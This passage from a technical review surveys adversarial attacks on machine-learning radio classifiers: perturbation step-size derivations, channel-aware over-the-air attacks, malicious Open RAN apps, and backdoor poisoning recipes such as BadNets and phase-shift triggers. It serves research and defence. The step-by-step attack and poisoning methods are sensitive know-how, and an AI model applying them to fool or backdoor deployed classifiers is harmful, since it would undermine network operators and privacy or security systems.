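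The wrap-around is realistic because an attacker can transmit a 128-sample pattern repeatedly. Any 128 consecutive samples at the receiver then contain the pattern shifted in this way. The convolutional filters may help explain why timing matters so little, since they respond to the same shape wherever it occurs.

The evidence for the black-box result is weaker. According to Flowers and colleagues, the attacker had the entire training dataset and lacked only the classifier's architecture and parameters. Someone attacking a real receiver would have to collect similar data first. Sadeghi and Larsson also added the perturbation directly to the recordings rather than transmitting it.

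### From a power ratio to a step size

Flowers and colleagues call this "direct access", because the attacker can set the numbers that enter the classifier. They treat it as a worst case and attack VT-CNN2 with FGSM, deriving its step size ε from the power ratio. (They write the ratio as signal over perturbation, so 10 dB in their paper is a PSR of −10 dB.)

The derivation has three steps. FGSM changes both I and Q by ε, so the perturbation's power in each sample is

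ε² + ε² = 2ε²

With s samples per symbol, its energy per symbol is 2sε². If the signal's energy per symbol is 1, this equals the PSR as a plain number:

2sε² = 10^(PSR/10), with PSR in dB

Solving for ε gives

ε = √( 10^(PSR/10) / (2s) )

For a PSR of −10 dB and eight samples per symbol, ε = √(0.1/16) ≈ 0.079. Other values follow in the same way:

| PSR | Perturbation's share of signal power | ε at 8 samples per symbol | PNR at an SNR of 10 dB |
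|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | equal | 0.250 | 10 dB |
| −10 dB | a tenth | 0.079 | 0 dB |
| −20 dB | a hundredth | 0.025 | −10 dB |
| −30 dB | a thousandth | 0.008 | −20 dB |

At −10 dB, FGSM lowered VT-CNN2's accuracy below the 9% expected from random guessing among 11 classes. Gaussian noise needed about six times as much power (8 dB more) to lower accuracy by the same amount. At −30 dB, FGSM still lowered accuracy more than noise did.

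Adversarial perturbations have a smaller advantage over random noise than a simple linear model predicts. In a linear model with 256 inputs, a perturbation aligned with the weights moves the score √256 = 16 times as far as a random one of equal size, a 24 dB advantage. But real noise also blurs the features that identify the modulation, and a network is unlikely to stay linear over such a large step.

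Flowers and colleagues compare their perturbation of 0.079 with the 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. The radio perturbation is 11 times larger, but the two inputs have different scales and the tasks differ. The photograph also had at least 196,608 numbers, compared with 256 for the radio signal, so the image attacker could combine far more small changes.

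### Longer recordings

If the number of inputs matters this much, a classifier that reads longer recordings should be easier to attack. To test this, Flowers and colleagues generated a second dataset with five modulations and trained three versions of the network on recordings of 128, 256 and 512 samples.

Without an attack, longer recordings gave higher accuracy at every SNR. Under FGSM, the 512-sample network was no longer the most accurate once the PSR rose above −55 dB, where ε is only about 0.0004. Above −15 dB the order was reversed, with the 128-sample network the most accurate and the 512-sample network the least.

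At a fixed PSR, a recording four times as long contains four times as much perturbation energy, all of which the attacker can use to cause the same error. The signal's energy grows in the same proportion, but the network benefits less from the increase than the attacker does. Some of the effect could also come from extra parameters, because the network's third layer grows with the length of the recording. Whatever the cause, the longer window that improves accuracy in ordinary use can reduce it under attack.

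### Which signals are easiest to fool?

How strong an attack must be depends heavily on the modulation. Flowers and colleagues followed single recordings as the attack grew stronger and measured the correct class's raw score minus the highest score of any other class, which is negative when the label is wrong. The classifier labeled a BPSK recording correctly until the PSR reached about −15 dB, but it mislabeled a QAM16 recording at about −30 dB, roughly a thirtieth of the power. These are only two recordings, so the gap is only an illustration.

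The network mistook the BPSK signal for other modulations that also encode data as points on the I/Q plane, and under the strongest attack it mistook the QAM16 signal for QAM64. Targeted attacks should therefore be easier between related modulations than between, for example, BPSK and an analogue one. For QAM16, more power did not always help the attacker. At the highest power the network chose the wrong label by only a narrow margin, and a weaker perturbation produced a wider one.

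*A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) also found that the loss of accuracy depends on the modulation. Accuracy fell less for 2FSK, which encodes bits by switching between two frequencies, than for others. The paper suggests this is because 2FSK keeps a constant amplitude.

Plotting a signal can reveal a perturbation that measuring power would not. BPSK carries its data in the I values and leaves Q close to zero, so FGSM's equal-sized steps up and down stand out in a plot of Q. The signal largely hides them in the I values. A photograph with rich detail throughout hides a perturbation better.

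### Do newer classifiers have the same weakness?

VT-CNN2 is old and small, and its training set has only 11 modulations. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the recurrent networks, transformers and hybrids that researchers have since turned to, and lists robustness among the open problems.

Three recent papers test residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers that make deeper networks easier to train. All three use recordings of 1,024 I/Q samples, eight times as long as those in RML2016.10a:

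- Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, attack a network trained on HisarMod2019.1, which has 26 modulations and five channel models.
- Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, use six types of signal with little noise, generated with the TorchSig software.
- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples for Radio Signal Automatic*, use the 10 dB recordings from RML2018.01A, a larger successor to the 2016 set with 24 modulations.

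| Paper | Attack and limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | five methods, PSR −20 dB | 92% to 98% of signals mislabelled |
| Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic | PGD, ε = 0.1 | accuracy falls from 100% to about 33% |
| Liu and colleagues, with a denoising defence | PGD, ε = 0.1 | accuracy falls from 70% to 42% |

Wen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the weakness persists. Their perturbation had only a hundredth of the signal's power (a PSR of −20 dB). Because the test signals had an SNR of 18 dB, the perturbation was slightly weaker than the noise (a PNR of −2 dB). Even plain FGSM fooled the network on 92% of the signals it had labelled correctly before the attack.

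The other two papers limit the change to each number rather than the total power of the change, so their results are hard to place on the same scale. If Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's signals have an average power of 1 per sample, ε = 0.1 corresponds to a PSR of at most −17 dB, though a different normalisation would change that figure. Accuracy of 33% is well above the 17% expected from guessing among six classes, but the undefended network had made no errors on clean signals. Liu and colleagues' result shows that an attack can remain effective against a defended classifier, but it shows less about the classifier itself because another network had already cleaned the signals.

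Zhang and colleagues, using the RML2016.10a dataset, report that transformers are vulnerable too. A transformer cuts the recording into short pieces and learns which pieces to relate to one another. This helps it find patterns across the whole signal, but an attacker can still use its gradient to fool it.

Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, used transfer attacks. They trained classifiers on RML2016.10a and tested them on attacked signals from RML2018.01A, using seven modulations selected from both datasets. A classifier trained only on clean signals was wrong 79.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% for random guessing among seven classes. The test does not show how many of these errors the perturbations caused, because changing datasets can cause many errors by itself.

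Jamming classifiers share the weakness of modulation classifiers. *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2025) tested five networks that identify the type of signal a jammer is sending. All five lost accuracy under attack, but by different amounts. The paper's own design still identified about 95% of the clearest signals, so the choice of architecture may matter.

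### Filters and access

Receivers commonly filter out noise outside a signal's frequency band before classifying the signal. Wen and colleagues sampled at 200 kHz and gave the eavesdropper a filter 135 kHz wide. Ordinary perturbations spread their power across the whole 200 kHz range, so the filter removes about a third of it.

The filter reduced FGSM's perturbation by 1.6 dB relative to the signal, or about 30% of its power. Yet the share of signals that FGSM fooled fell from 92% to 41%, and the shares for PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack also fell to about 45%. These perturbations apparently depended heavily on frequencies with little or no signal.

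An attacker who expects the filter can avoid most of this loss. Wen and colleagues apply an assumed filter to the gradient at each step, which keeps the perturbation inside the signal's band. They then change only the parts of the recording that most influence the classifier. This attack fooled the network on 93% of signals before filtering and 90% afterwards, and on at least 88% with nearly every other filter type and width they tried. Accounting for the printer and camera similarly helps attacks on printed images.

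Flowers and colleagues consider direct access unrealistic for most radio attacks because the attacker would have to compromise the receiver's signal processing. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic see a more plausible route in Open-RAN, a way of building mobile networks from parts made by different vendors. Those parts pass recorded signals to one another and store them for training, and an attacker with access to that data could alter it without transmitting anything.

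## Do attacks on radio classifiers survive real transmission?

Most radio attackers have no access to a receiver's data, so they must send the perturbation through the air, where noise, distance and timing errors change it. How much it changes depends largely on where it joins the legitimate signal.

### Three positions for the attacker

Flowers and colleagues describe three positions for an attacker. In "direct access", the attacker is inside the receiver. In "self protect", the attacker is at the transmitter, and is usually a sender hiding from an eavesdropper. In "cover", the attacker is a separate emitter, which could hide the signals of several small devices that lack the power or space to do it themselves.

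| Position | Where the perturbation joins the signal | What the attacker must know besides the model | Effect on the intended receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the receiver | in software, after reception | the recording, which already includes the channel's effects | none |
| At the transmitter | before transmission | its own signal, and the likely noise, timing and frequency errors at the eavesdropper | more bit errors |
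| Separate emitter | in the air, at the target's antenna | the signal as the target receives it, its timing, and the channel from emitter to target | possible interference |

With a directional antenna, a sender who knows where the intended receiver is can aim at it, which weakens the signal that reaches the eavesdropper. A separate emitter with such an antenna can aim at the eavesdropper, with little effect on the intended receiver.

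### Hiding a signal from an eavesdropper

A sender who perturbs its own signal to fool an eavesdropper's classifier must still get its message through to the intended receiver. Flowers and colleagues therefore measured both the classifier's accuracy and the intended receiver's bit error rate, the share of bits it decodes wrongly. They used FGSM with full knowledge of the eavesdropper's classifier, VT-CNN2, and ran ten thousand trials at each noise level. Software simulated the transmitter, the channel and both receivers, although they describe the attacks as "over the air".

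Flowers and colleagues got their best result with BPSK. At a PSR of −4 dB, where the perturbation has 40% of the signal's power, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 0% with no visible rise in the bit error rate. This happened only at SNRs (measured per symbol) above 15 dB, where bit errors are so rare that a simulation can hardly measure them. At an SNR of 10 dB, a sender using a weaker perturbation, at a PSR of −8 dB, needed about 2 dB (nearly 60%) more transmission power to keep its original bit error rate.

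Other modulations pay more because their points on the I/Q plane are closer together. A receiver decodes each symbol as the nearest point, so an error occurs when something pushes the symbol more than halfway to a neighbour. The table gives that halfway distance for a signal with an average power of 1, alongside the simulated cost of hiding it:

| Modulation | Halfway distance | Cost to the sender |
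|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.00 | about 2 dB more power at a PSR of −8 dB, about 4 dB more at −4 dB |
| QPSK | 0.71 | about 4 dB more power to bring the classifier's accuracy below 20% |
| 8PSK | 0.38 | bit errors even without noise at a PSR of −8 dB or higher |
| QAM16 | 0.32 | 16% of bits wrong without noise at a PSR of −4 dB, 25% at 0 dB |

The perturbation's amplitude is about 0.40 at a PSR of −8 dB and 0.63 at −4 dB. If it pushes in one direction for a whole symbol, it can cause errors by itself in 8PSK at −8 dB and in QAM16 at −4 dB, but not in BPSK or QPSK at either level. A sender using 8PSK would need an error-correcting code, which uses up part of the data rate. With the strongest attacks on QAM16, the classifier was more accurate on the perturbed signal than on an ordinary signal with the same bit error rate, so the sender would do better to lower its power instead.

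Noise at the eavesdropper can also undo the attack. An eavesdropper with a clear copy of a BPSK signal mislabelled it almost every time at a PSR of −8 dB, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still got it right 20% of the time. In one BPSK recording with a perturbation at −10 dB, adding noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to restore the correct label on average. The sender therefore has the best chance of fooling an eavesdropper who is close by. Against a distant one, transmitting at lower power or with a directional antenna may work better.

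Small errors in the eavesdropper's own processing also weaken the attack. An eavesdropper doesn't know exactly when a transmission starts, so it rarely cuts the signal into the same 128-sample pieces that the sender used to compute the perturbation. At a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples, half a symbol, raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. A centre-frequency error of only 0.1% of the sampling rate raised accuracy by about 10%. Sadeghi and Larsson showed that universal perturbations can tolerate timing shifts, but Flowers and colleagues did not test one.

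FGSM doesn't account for the intended receiver, so a better design could cause fewer bit errors. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* presents an attack meant to fool the eavesdropper while keeping the bit error rate low. The sender still needs the eavesdropper's model or a good surrogate, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

### What a channel does to a perturbation

A separate emitter faces a problem that the sender mostly avoids. In the simplest case, a channel multiplies the amplitude of every I/Q sample by a gain g and turns its phase by an angle t:

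I′ = g (I cos t − Q sin t)

Q′ = g (I sin t + Q cos t)

Suppose the attacker sends a perturbation δ that points along the gradient of the loss, which is the best direction under a power limit. If δ arrived unchanged, it would raise the loss by about δ · ∇ₓL. After the channel has turned it into δ′, the first-order effect is

δ′ · ∇ₓL = g cos t × (δ · ∇ₓL)

For each pair of I and Q values (a, b) in the direction of the gradient, the dot product with the same pair rotated by an angle t is a(a cos t − b sin t) + b(a sin t + b cos t). The sin t terms cancel, leaving (a² + b²) cos t.

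An attacker can make up for low channel gain by transmitting more power. If the channel halves the amplitude, four times the power restores it, but extra power can't correct a phase shift. A 45-degree shift leaves 71% of the perturbation's first-order effect, and a 90-degree shift removes it entirely. At 180 degrees, the perturbation lowers the loss, which helps the classifier.

Phase errors of this size are easy to make. Wi-Fi at 2.4 GHz has a wavelength of about 12.5 centimetres, so a path 3 centimetres longer than the attacker expected shifts the phase by about 90 degrees. The perturbation's phase relative to the legitimate signal at the target's antenna is what matters. A sender hiding its own transmission keeps the two aligned, because both leave the same transmitter and the channel shifts them equally.

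The formula applies to small perturbations, for which the loss is roughly linear. A strong perturbation with the wrong phase can still cause errors, as any strong interference can.

### Designing for one channel or several

*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* simulates a separate emitter attacking the VT-CNN2 classifier. In the simulation, the perturbation weakens with distance, and each I/Q sample has its own random channel value. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation designed without accounting for the channel barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, as long as the perturbation was weak compared with the noise.

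One apparent solution is to divide the wanted perturbation by the channel, so that it has the right shape on arrival. But this spends most of the attacker's power where the channel is weakest. Take two samples with gains of 1 and 0.1, equal slopes and a total perturbation power of 1. Dividing by the channel delivers an amplitude of about 0.1 to each, and their combined push is 0.2. The paper's best method instead multiplies the gradient by the complex conjugate of the channel, written H*:

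δ ∝ H* ∇ₓL

The conjugate cancels each phase shift in advance and puts more power where the channel is strong. In the example, it delivers an amplitude of about 1 to the first sample and 0.01 to the second, so the combined push is five times as large. In the simulations, a non-targeted attack based on this idea reduced accuracy more than the other methods at most power levels.

This attacker knows the model, the received signal and the exact channel. The researchers removed these one at a time and found that knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. An attacker who knows the channel's statistics but not the exact channel can simulate many possible channels, compute a perturbation for each and transmit the perturbations' first principal component, the direction they most have in common. This worked much less well than the attack by someone who knew the exact channel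 but used one perturbation for every signal, built from 40 earlier recordings.

The attack was weaker still when the attacker didn't know the model. When the attacker's surrogate had one more hidden layer than the target, the attack did only about as well at high power as one that ignored the channel. Real channels usually vary more slowly than the simulated one, which takes a new value for every sample, so an attacker might find them easier to estimate. But the simulation also aligns the perturbation perfectly with the signal, which a real emitter would have to achieve itself.

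The dependence on the channel also makes the attack selective. In a test with two receivers, a perturbation designed for one had no effect on the other. This suits an attacker with a single target, but not one facing, for example, an authentication system with sensors in several places. For m receivers, the *Channel-Aware* paper combines the gradients before choosing a direction:

δ ∝ w₁H₁*∇L₁ + w₂H₂*∇L₂ + … + w_m H_m*∇L_m

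Here Hᵢ is the channel to receiver i, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient for its classifier, and wᵢ is the weight given to that receiver. This joint design fooled both receivers more often than the sum of two separately designed perturbations did. When one channel was stronger, giving more weight to the receiver with the weaker channel worked best.

Attacking more receivers at once takes more power. If the best perturbation directions for m receivers are perpendicular and equally strong, a perturbation of fixed power split equally among them has 1/√m of its full effect on each. Attacking all m receivers as effectively as one would then take m times the power.

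### Radio fingerprints

A transmitter's radio fingerprint is the set of hardware imperfections that let a classifier identify it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on such classifiers with 20 commercial LoRa devices. The devices made real transmissions two metres from a software-defined radio in an office. The three classifiers were a convolutional network and two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU), and each identified devices with more than 92% accuracy.

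When the attacker had full knowledge of the convolutional network, PGD at a PSR of −30 dB reduced the network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. Making the network mistake other devices for one chosen device, as an impersonator would want, took more power. The network assigned 21.3% of packets to the chosen device at −30 dB and 71.6% at −25 dB. These shares include the chosen device's own packets, which would make up 10% of an even mixture from ten devices.

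PGD needs a new perturbation for each packet, so Ma and colleagues used universal perturbations for their more realistic tests. In the hardest one, the attacker worked with ten different devices and used a GRU as the surrogate for a convolutional target network. They also allowed for the time an attacker needs to detect a packet. A LoRa packet in this test opens with eight identical preamble symbols, each lasting about a millisecond. The simulated attacker listened to two of them and waited up to another millisecond, so the perturbation covered only about 63% to 75% of the preamble.

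At a PSR of −18 dB, the network misidentified 81.7% of packets (80.5% in the paper's conclusion), compared with less than 1% under random noise of the same power. The highest possible rate was about 90%, because a strong universal perturbation makes the network assign every packet to the same device, which is correct for a tenth of them. Perturbations computed from one day's recordings also worked on recordings from other days, so the attacker would not need to update them often.

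However, Ma and colleagues added the perturbations in software instead of transmitting them, and they simulated the late start too. They applied the perturbations to the classifier's input, a spectrogram, which shows how a signal's power is spread over time and frequency. A real attacker would have to find a radio signal that produces the same change after the receiver's processing, and the spectrogram of two overlapping signals is generally not the sum of their separate spectrograms. The PSR also compares these processed inputs, so we can't use the −18 dB figure to work out how much power a transmitter would need. The test is good evidence that the perturbations transfer between devices and models, but it doesn't show whether they would survive transmission over a radio channel.

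### Wi-Fi that recognizes people's movements

A Wi-Fi router begins each packet with a known training signal. The receiving device compares what arrives with what the router sent to estimate the channel. People moving around a room change the channel, so a classifier can use a series of these estimates to detect whether someone is, for example, walking, falling or lying down. A malicious device could monitor people this way without their consent.

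Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, use the router to attack such a classifier. Their system, GRAW, alters only the training signal. If the router sends x + b in place of the expected x, and the true channel is h, the device's estimate (ignoring noise) is

ĥ = h (x + b) / x = h + h · b/x

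The relative error in the estimate ĥ is b/x, whatever the channel. The router can therefore control this error without first cancelling a phase rotation. But the device also uses ĥ to decode the rest of the packet, so an error that is too large will damage ordinary communication.

The router has no information about the classifier or which stretch of time the classifier will treat as one activity. Kim and colleagues first train a surrogate classifier on recordings of known activities and use it to compute gradient-based perturbations for complete recordings. They then train a second network to approximate those perturbations from only the five most recent channel estimates, because future estimates aren't available during an attack. The attack is "zero-knowledge" in that it requires no knowledge of the target system, but the attacker still needs labelled examples of the activities.

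Most of the tests applied the perturbations in software to recorded channel data, but one experiment transmitted them. Two software-defined radios, each with two antennas, exchanged 1,000-byte packets while GRAW computed each perturbation in 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between updates. At a PSR of −4 dB, the attack's success rate was over 50% and 99.7% of packets arrived correctly, compared with 96.3% of packets at −3 dB. The live attacks followed much the same trend as those in software and were slightly more successful at low power.

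"Success" here means the relative loss of accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy without the attack and A the accuracy with it. If the classifier starts at 90%, a success rate of 50% leaves it at 45%, still more than twice the 20% expected from guessing among the experiment's five activities. Reducing it to guessing took a PSR of about −2 dB. (Kim and colleagues calculate PSR from amplitudes rather than power, so their values are not directly comparable with those of Flowers and colleagues.)

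The delivery rate is high partly because the errors were concentrated in a few packets, which were ruined by a bad channel estimate, while nearly all the others had none. At −4 dB, about 3 bits in 10,000 were wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, a packet of 8,000 bits would have contained 2.4 of them on average, and only about 9% of packets would have arrived intact.

This is the strongest evidence here that a perturbation can survive real transmission, but the attacker had the unusual advantage of controlling the transmitter and could alter the signal the classifier depends on. An outsider with a separate antenna would still have to deal with timing and phase. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips also don't let software alter the training signal, so manufacturers would have to add that feature. Kim and colleagues recommend turning it on only when necessary, because strongly affecting the classifier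 also noticeably degrades the connection.

### Altering data inside a mobile network

Attacks on classifiers in Open RAN mobile networks can bypass the radio channel. Operators of these networks can install apps from other companies on a controller that manages the radio equipment. Apps called xApps make decisions within 10 milliseconds to a second, while rApps make slower ones. The apps share data about the network, and one with permission to write to the shared database can change the input to another app's classifier.

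Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built a malicious xApp on an experimental LTE/5G network to attack a classifier that detects whether a jammer is interfering with users' transmissions. One version of the classifier read spectrograms, and the other read four performance measurements over 15 periods. By changing each input value by at most 0.1, the xApp reduced the spectrogram version's accuracy from 98% to 0% and the other version's from 97.9% to 3.7%.

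The classifier has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy near zero means the attacker has reversed almost every answer, making the network miss real interference and respond to interference that isn't there. The network's performance fell as a result. The phones' signals travelled through the air, but the perturbation existed only as altered data in the controller.

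*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the model. A malicious app observes the target's inputs and decisions and trains a surrogate on those pairs. An xApp may have too little time to compute a perturbation for each input, so the attacker prepares a universal one in advance. A targeted version tries to cause the wrong decision that is likely to harm the network most.

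Gajjar and colleagues tested the attack on an interference-detecting xApp in a real LTE/5G test network and on a power-saving rApp in an emulator. They report that it worked about as well as the best white-box attacks. Much of this success comes from the attacker's position, because an app inside the controller can observe every input and output, while a distant transmitter can't.

Getting into that position is the main obstacle. Open RAN's security rules require operators to authenticate apps, check them for tampering, and restrict each app's access to data. Gajjar and colleagues argue that these safeguards can fail. A signed app may contain malicious code that stays dormant until after approval, as sometimes happens in mobile app stores, and most controllers don't monitor how an app behaves once it is running. An operator may also mistakenly give an app permission to write data it only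 needs to read. Gajjar and colleagues cite several breaches at telecom companies as evidence that access controls fail in practice, though none of those breaches involved an attack on a classifier.

An attacker who can write to the database could simply enter false values. A small perturbation is harder to spot, but that matters only if someone checks the data.

### Would plain jamming work as well?

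A jammer needs to know the target's frequency band and have enough power, but it doesn't need a gradient, surrogate model or exact timing. Flowers and colleagues measured FGSM's 8 dB advantage over random noise in a direct-access test, and a separate emitter could easily lose that advantage in the channel. By the cosine rule, a phase error of 67 degrees causes an 8 dB loss, so with a random phase the attacker would keep an advantage over noise only about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough because the rule ignores the damage a misaligned perturbation still does as ordinary interference.

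Someone who only wants a classifier to fail, and doesn't mind being noticed, will usually find jamming simpler than an adversarial perturbation. A perturbation is more useful when the legitimate communication has to continue. For example, a Wi-Fi user could defeat activity recognition by jamming the router's packets, but would also lose the connection. A sender hiding its modulation has a similar reason to avoid adding noise, which would also reach the intended receiver.

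Jamming also doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the classifier gives. Noise may stop an authentication system from recognising a device, but it won't reliably make one device pass for another. In an Open RAN network, an attacker could combine jamming with an adversarial attack, using a jammer to disrupt users' transmissions and a malicious app to make the interference classifier report no interference.

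## What can an attacker do who can alter the training data?

An evasion attacker has to perturb every input, and a radio attacker also has to get the phase and timing right. Someone who can alter the training data can build the error into the model instead. The training program then minimises

sum over clean examples of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + sum over poisoned examples of L(θ, x′ⱼ, y′ⱼ)

and treats both sums alike. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples so that training ends with parameters that suit the attacker.

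### Spoiling the model, or one answer

The crudest aim is to make the model inaccurate on everything. An attacker can do this by adding examples with wrong labels, known as label flipping, though these may need to make up a large share of the data. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an attack by Nelson and co-workers, who filled junk messages with words from legitimate mail so that a spam filter trained on them would block real messages too. The model's owner will probably notice the fall in accuracy. An early defence discards any example that lowers accuracy when added to the training set.

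Targeted poisoning changes the classifier's answer for one input or a few, such as photographs of one person. It leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it is much harder to detect than poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. An attacker who controls the labels need only add several copies of the chosen input with the wrong label. However, targeted poisoning requires the attacker to choose the input before training. A backdoor removes that restriction, because the attacker chooses only a trigger and can later put it on any input.

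### How a network learns a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in image networks as follows:

1. Choose a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and a target label.
2. Copy a random share of the training images and add the trigger to the copies.
3. Give the copies the target label.
4. Train the network as usual on the clean and marked images together.
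5. Once the network is in use, put the trigger on any input that should get the target label.

A logistic classifier shows why a small share of marked images can be enough. Suppose the input x_T is the brightness of the corner pixel and w_T is its weight. The gradient for that weight is

∂L/∂w_T = (p − y) · x_T

where p is the score for the target label, and y is 1 for images with that label and 0 for the rest. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner is always dark in ordinary handwritten digits, so x_T is zero and the clean images never change this weight. Only the marked images do, and they all push it in the same direction. A deep network is more complicated, but the researchers found filters in its first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

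The backdoored network mislabelled 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for one without the backdoor, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits containing the trigger. An ordinary test set can't reveal the backdoor because none of its images contain the trigger. A tester would have to guess the trigger, and even a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels can have 512 patterns in 676 positions on a 28-by-28 image, which makes 346,112 candidates.

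Gu and colleagues also backdoored a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 pictures. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The networks labelled 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. A real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office had the same effect. The note needed no special pattern, unlike the stickers in an evasion attack.

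Average accuracy on clean signs barely changed with the square and the flower. With the bomb, it fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately, and knew how well a network trained on unaltered data performs, might have become suspicious.

### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looks through such a training set will see stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only the inputs. In a targeted version by Shafahi and co-workers, the attacker starts with an ordinary picture b of, say, a speed-limit sign, and chooses one picture t of a stop sign for the model to mislabel. The poisoned picture x is the solution to

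minimise over x: ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here φ(x) is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term gives x nearly the same internal features as t. The second keeps x looking like a speed-limit sign, so a reviewer will correctly label it as one. Using x as a training image therefore trains the network to associate features like t's with speed-limit signs, and it may then mislabel t.

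In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The network could ignore the trigger if the objects were easy to recognise, so the attacker may also disturb their usual features. Vassilev and colleagues say these backdoors typically need more poisoned examples but are more realistic, because many attackers can't change labels. One version uses a natural-looking reflection as its trigger.

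### Routes into the training set

Developers often collect pictures from the web, where anybody can post them. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of some public datasets. Some of these datasets are lists of web addresses, so a person who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures it used to host. In *SoK*, a review of research on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) mention that an attacker could also put stickers on physical stop signs and hope that someone photographs them for a training set.

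A contractor who labels pictures controls the labels but perhaps not the images. The contractor could still plant a backdoor by using something already in the pictures as the trigger, for example by labelling every graffitied stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

Outsourced training gives the attacker far more control. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer specifies the network's architecture and tests the result on private data, but the contractor can change everything else. Someone who publishes a model for others to download has similar power, even if users retrain it. When the researchers took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained it on clean Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger.

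They then multiplied the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before retraining, which reduced accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell to 68.3%, compared with 72.7% for a network with no backdoor. But a user who downloaded only the backdoored model would have had no clean network to compare it with.

### Phase shifts as a trigger

*Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) applies backdoor attacks to radio-signal classifiers. The attacker rotates every I/Q sample in a training recording by the same angle and gives the recording the target label. To activate the backdoor, the attacker transmits a signal with the same rotation. A simple channel rotates all the samples equally, so the attacker's rotation survives even if the attacker knows nothing about the channel. Some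 angles don't work. For example, rotating a QAM16 signal by 90 degrees moves its sixteen points onto one another, so the result looks like ordinary QAM16.

The test used recordings from RML2016.10a and a classifier trained to distinguish QAM16 from 8PSK. With 100 poisoned recordings, or 10% of the total, the classifier labelled more than 90% of marked QAM16 signals as 8PSK at every SNR. Its accuracy on clean signals stayed close to normal even with 400 poisoned recordings. A two-class classifier is easy to attack, though, because each signal has only one possible wrong label.

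The attack also depends on clean signals having a fairly consistent phase. If their phases were random, some would carry the trigger by chance. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried randomly rotating the training data as a defence, and accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52% at an SNR of 10 dB. This suggests that the classifier relied on consistent phase.

### A trigger made by an amplifier

The phase-shift attacker edits recordings that have already been collected. Salmi and Bogucka (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, instead create the trigger before transmission, using distortion from the transmitter's power amplifier. In their model, the amplifier leaves samples with amplitudes below a limit A unchanged and clips the rest to A. The signals use OFDM, a format common in Wi-Fi and mobile networks that produces high peaks because it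 adds many narrow signals together.

The attacker looks for samples just below the limit and raises them slightly past it. For a sample of amplitude |s|,

added amplitude = A − |s| + ε if A − |s| ≤ 0.1A, and 0 otherwise

where ε is a small constant. The amplifier then clips these samples too. The trigger is the difference between the amplifier's output with and without the change.

The attacker's changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary distortion. The simulation sets A 3 dB above the signal's average level. If the amplitudes follow the usual distribution for OFDM, about 14% of samples already exceed A, and another 6% lie in the band just below it. The attacker therefore changes about 10 of the 160 samples in each OFDM symbol, the block transmitted at one time.

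Salmi and Bogucka tested the attack entirely in software, with 10,000 OFDM symbols, 11 modulations and the VT-CNN2 classifier. With 5% of the symbols poisoned and an SNR of 8 dB, the classifier gave the target label to about 95% of marked signals. The success rate stayed above 92% at SNRs from −8 to 10 dB. The phase-shift attack needed 12% of the data poisoned to reach 95%. Accuracy on clean signals stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

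The attack needs more access than the word "physical" suggests, because the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned samples, which requires access to the dataset or control of the training. The test also makes the backdoor easy to activate. A separate transmitter is supposed to send the trigger at the same time as the legitimate signal, but the simulation adds the trigger directly to the received signal, with no separate channel or timing error for the trigger.

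The trigger in the 2019 paper was a rotation of the sender's own signal, so it passed through the same channel as that signal. Salmi and Bogucka cite the paper as evidence that a fading channel doesn't affect triggers, but a separately transmitted waveform would have the phase and timing problems that weaken other over-the-air attacks.

### Who could insert 5,500 recordings?

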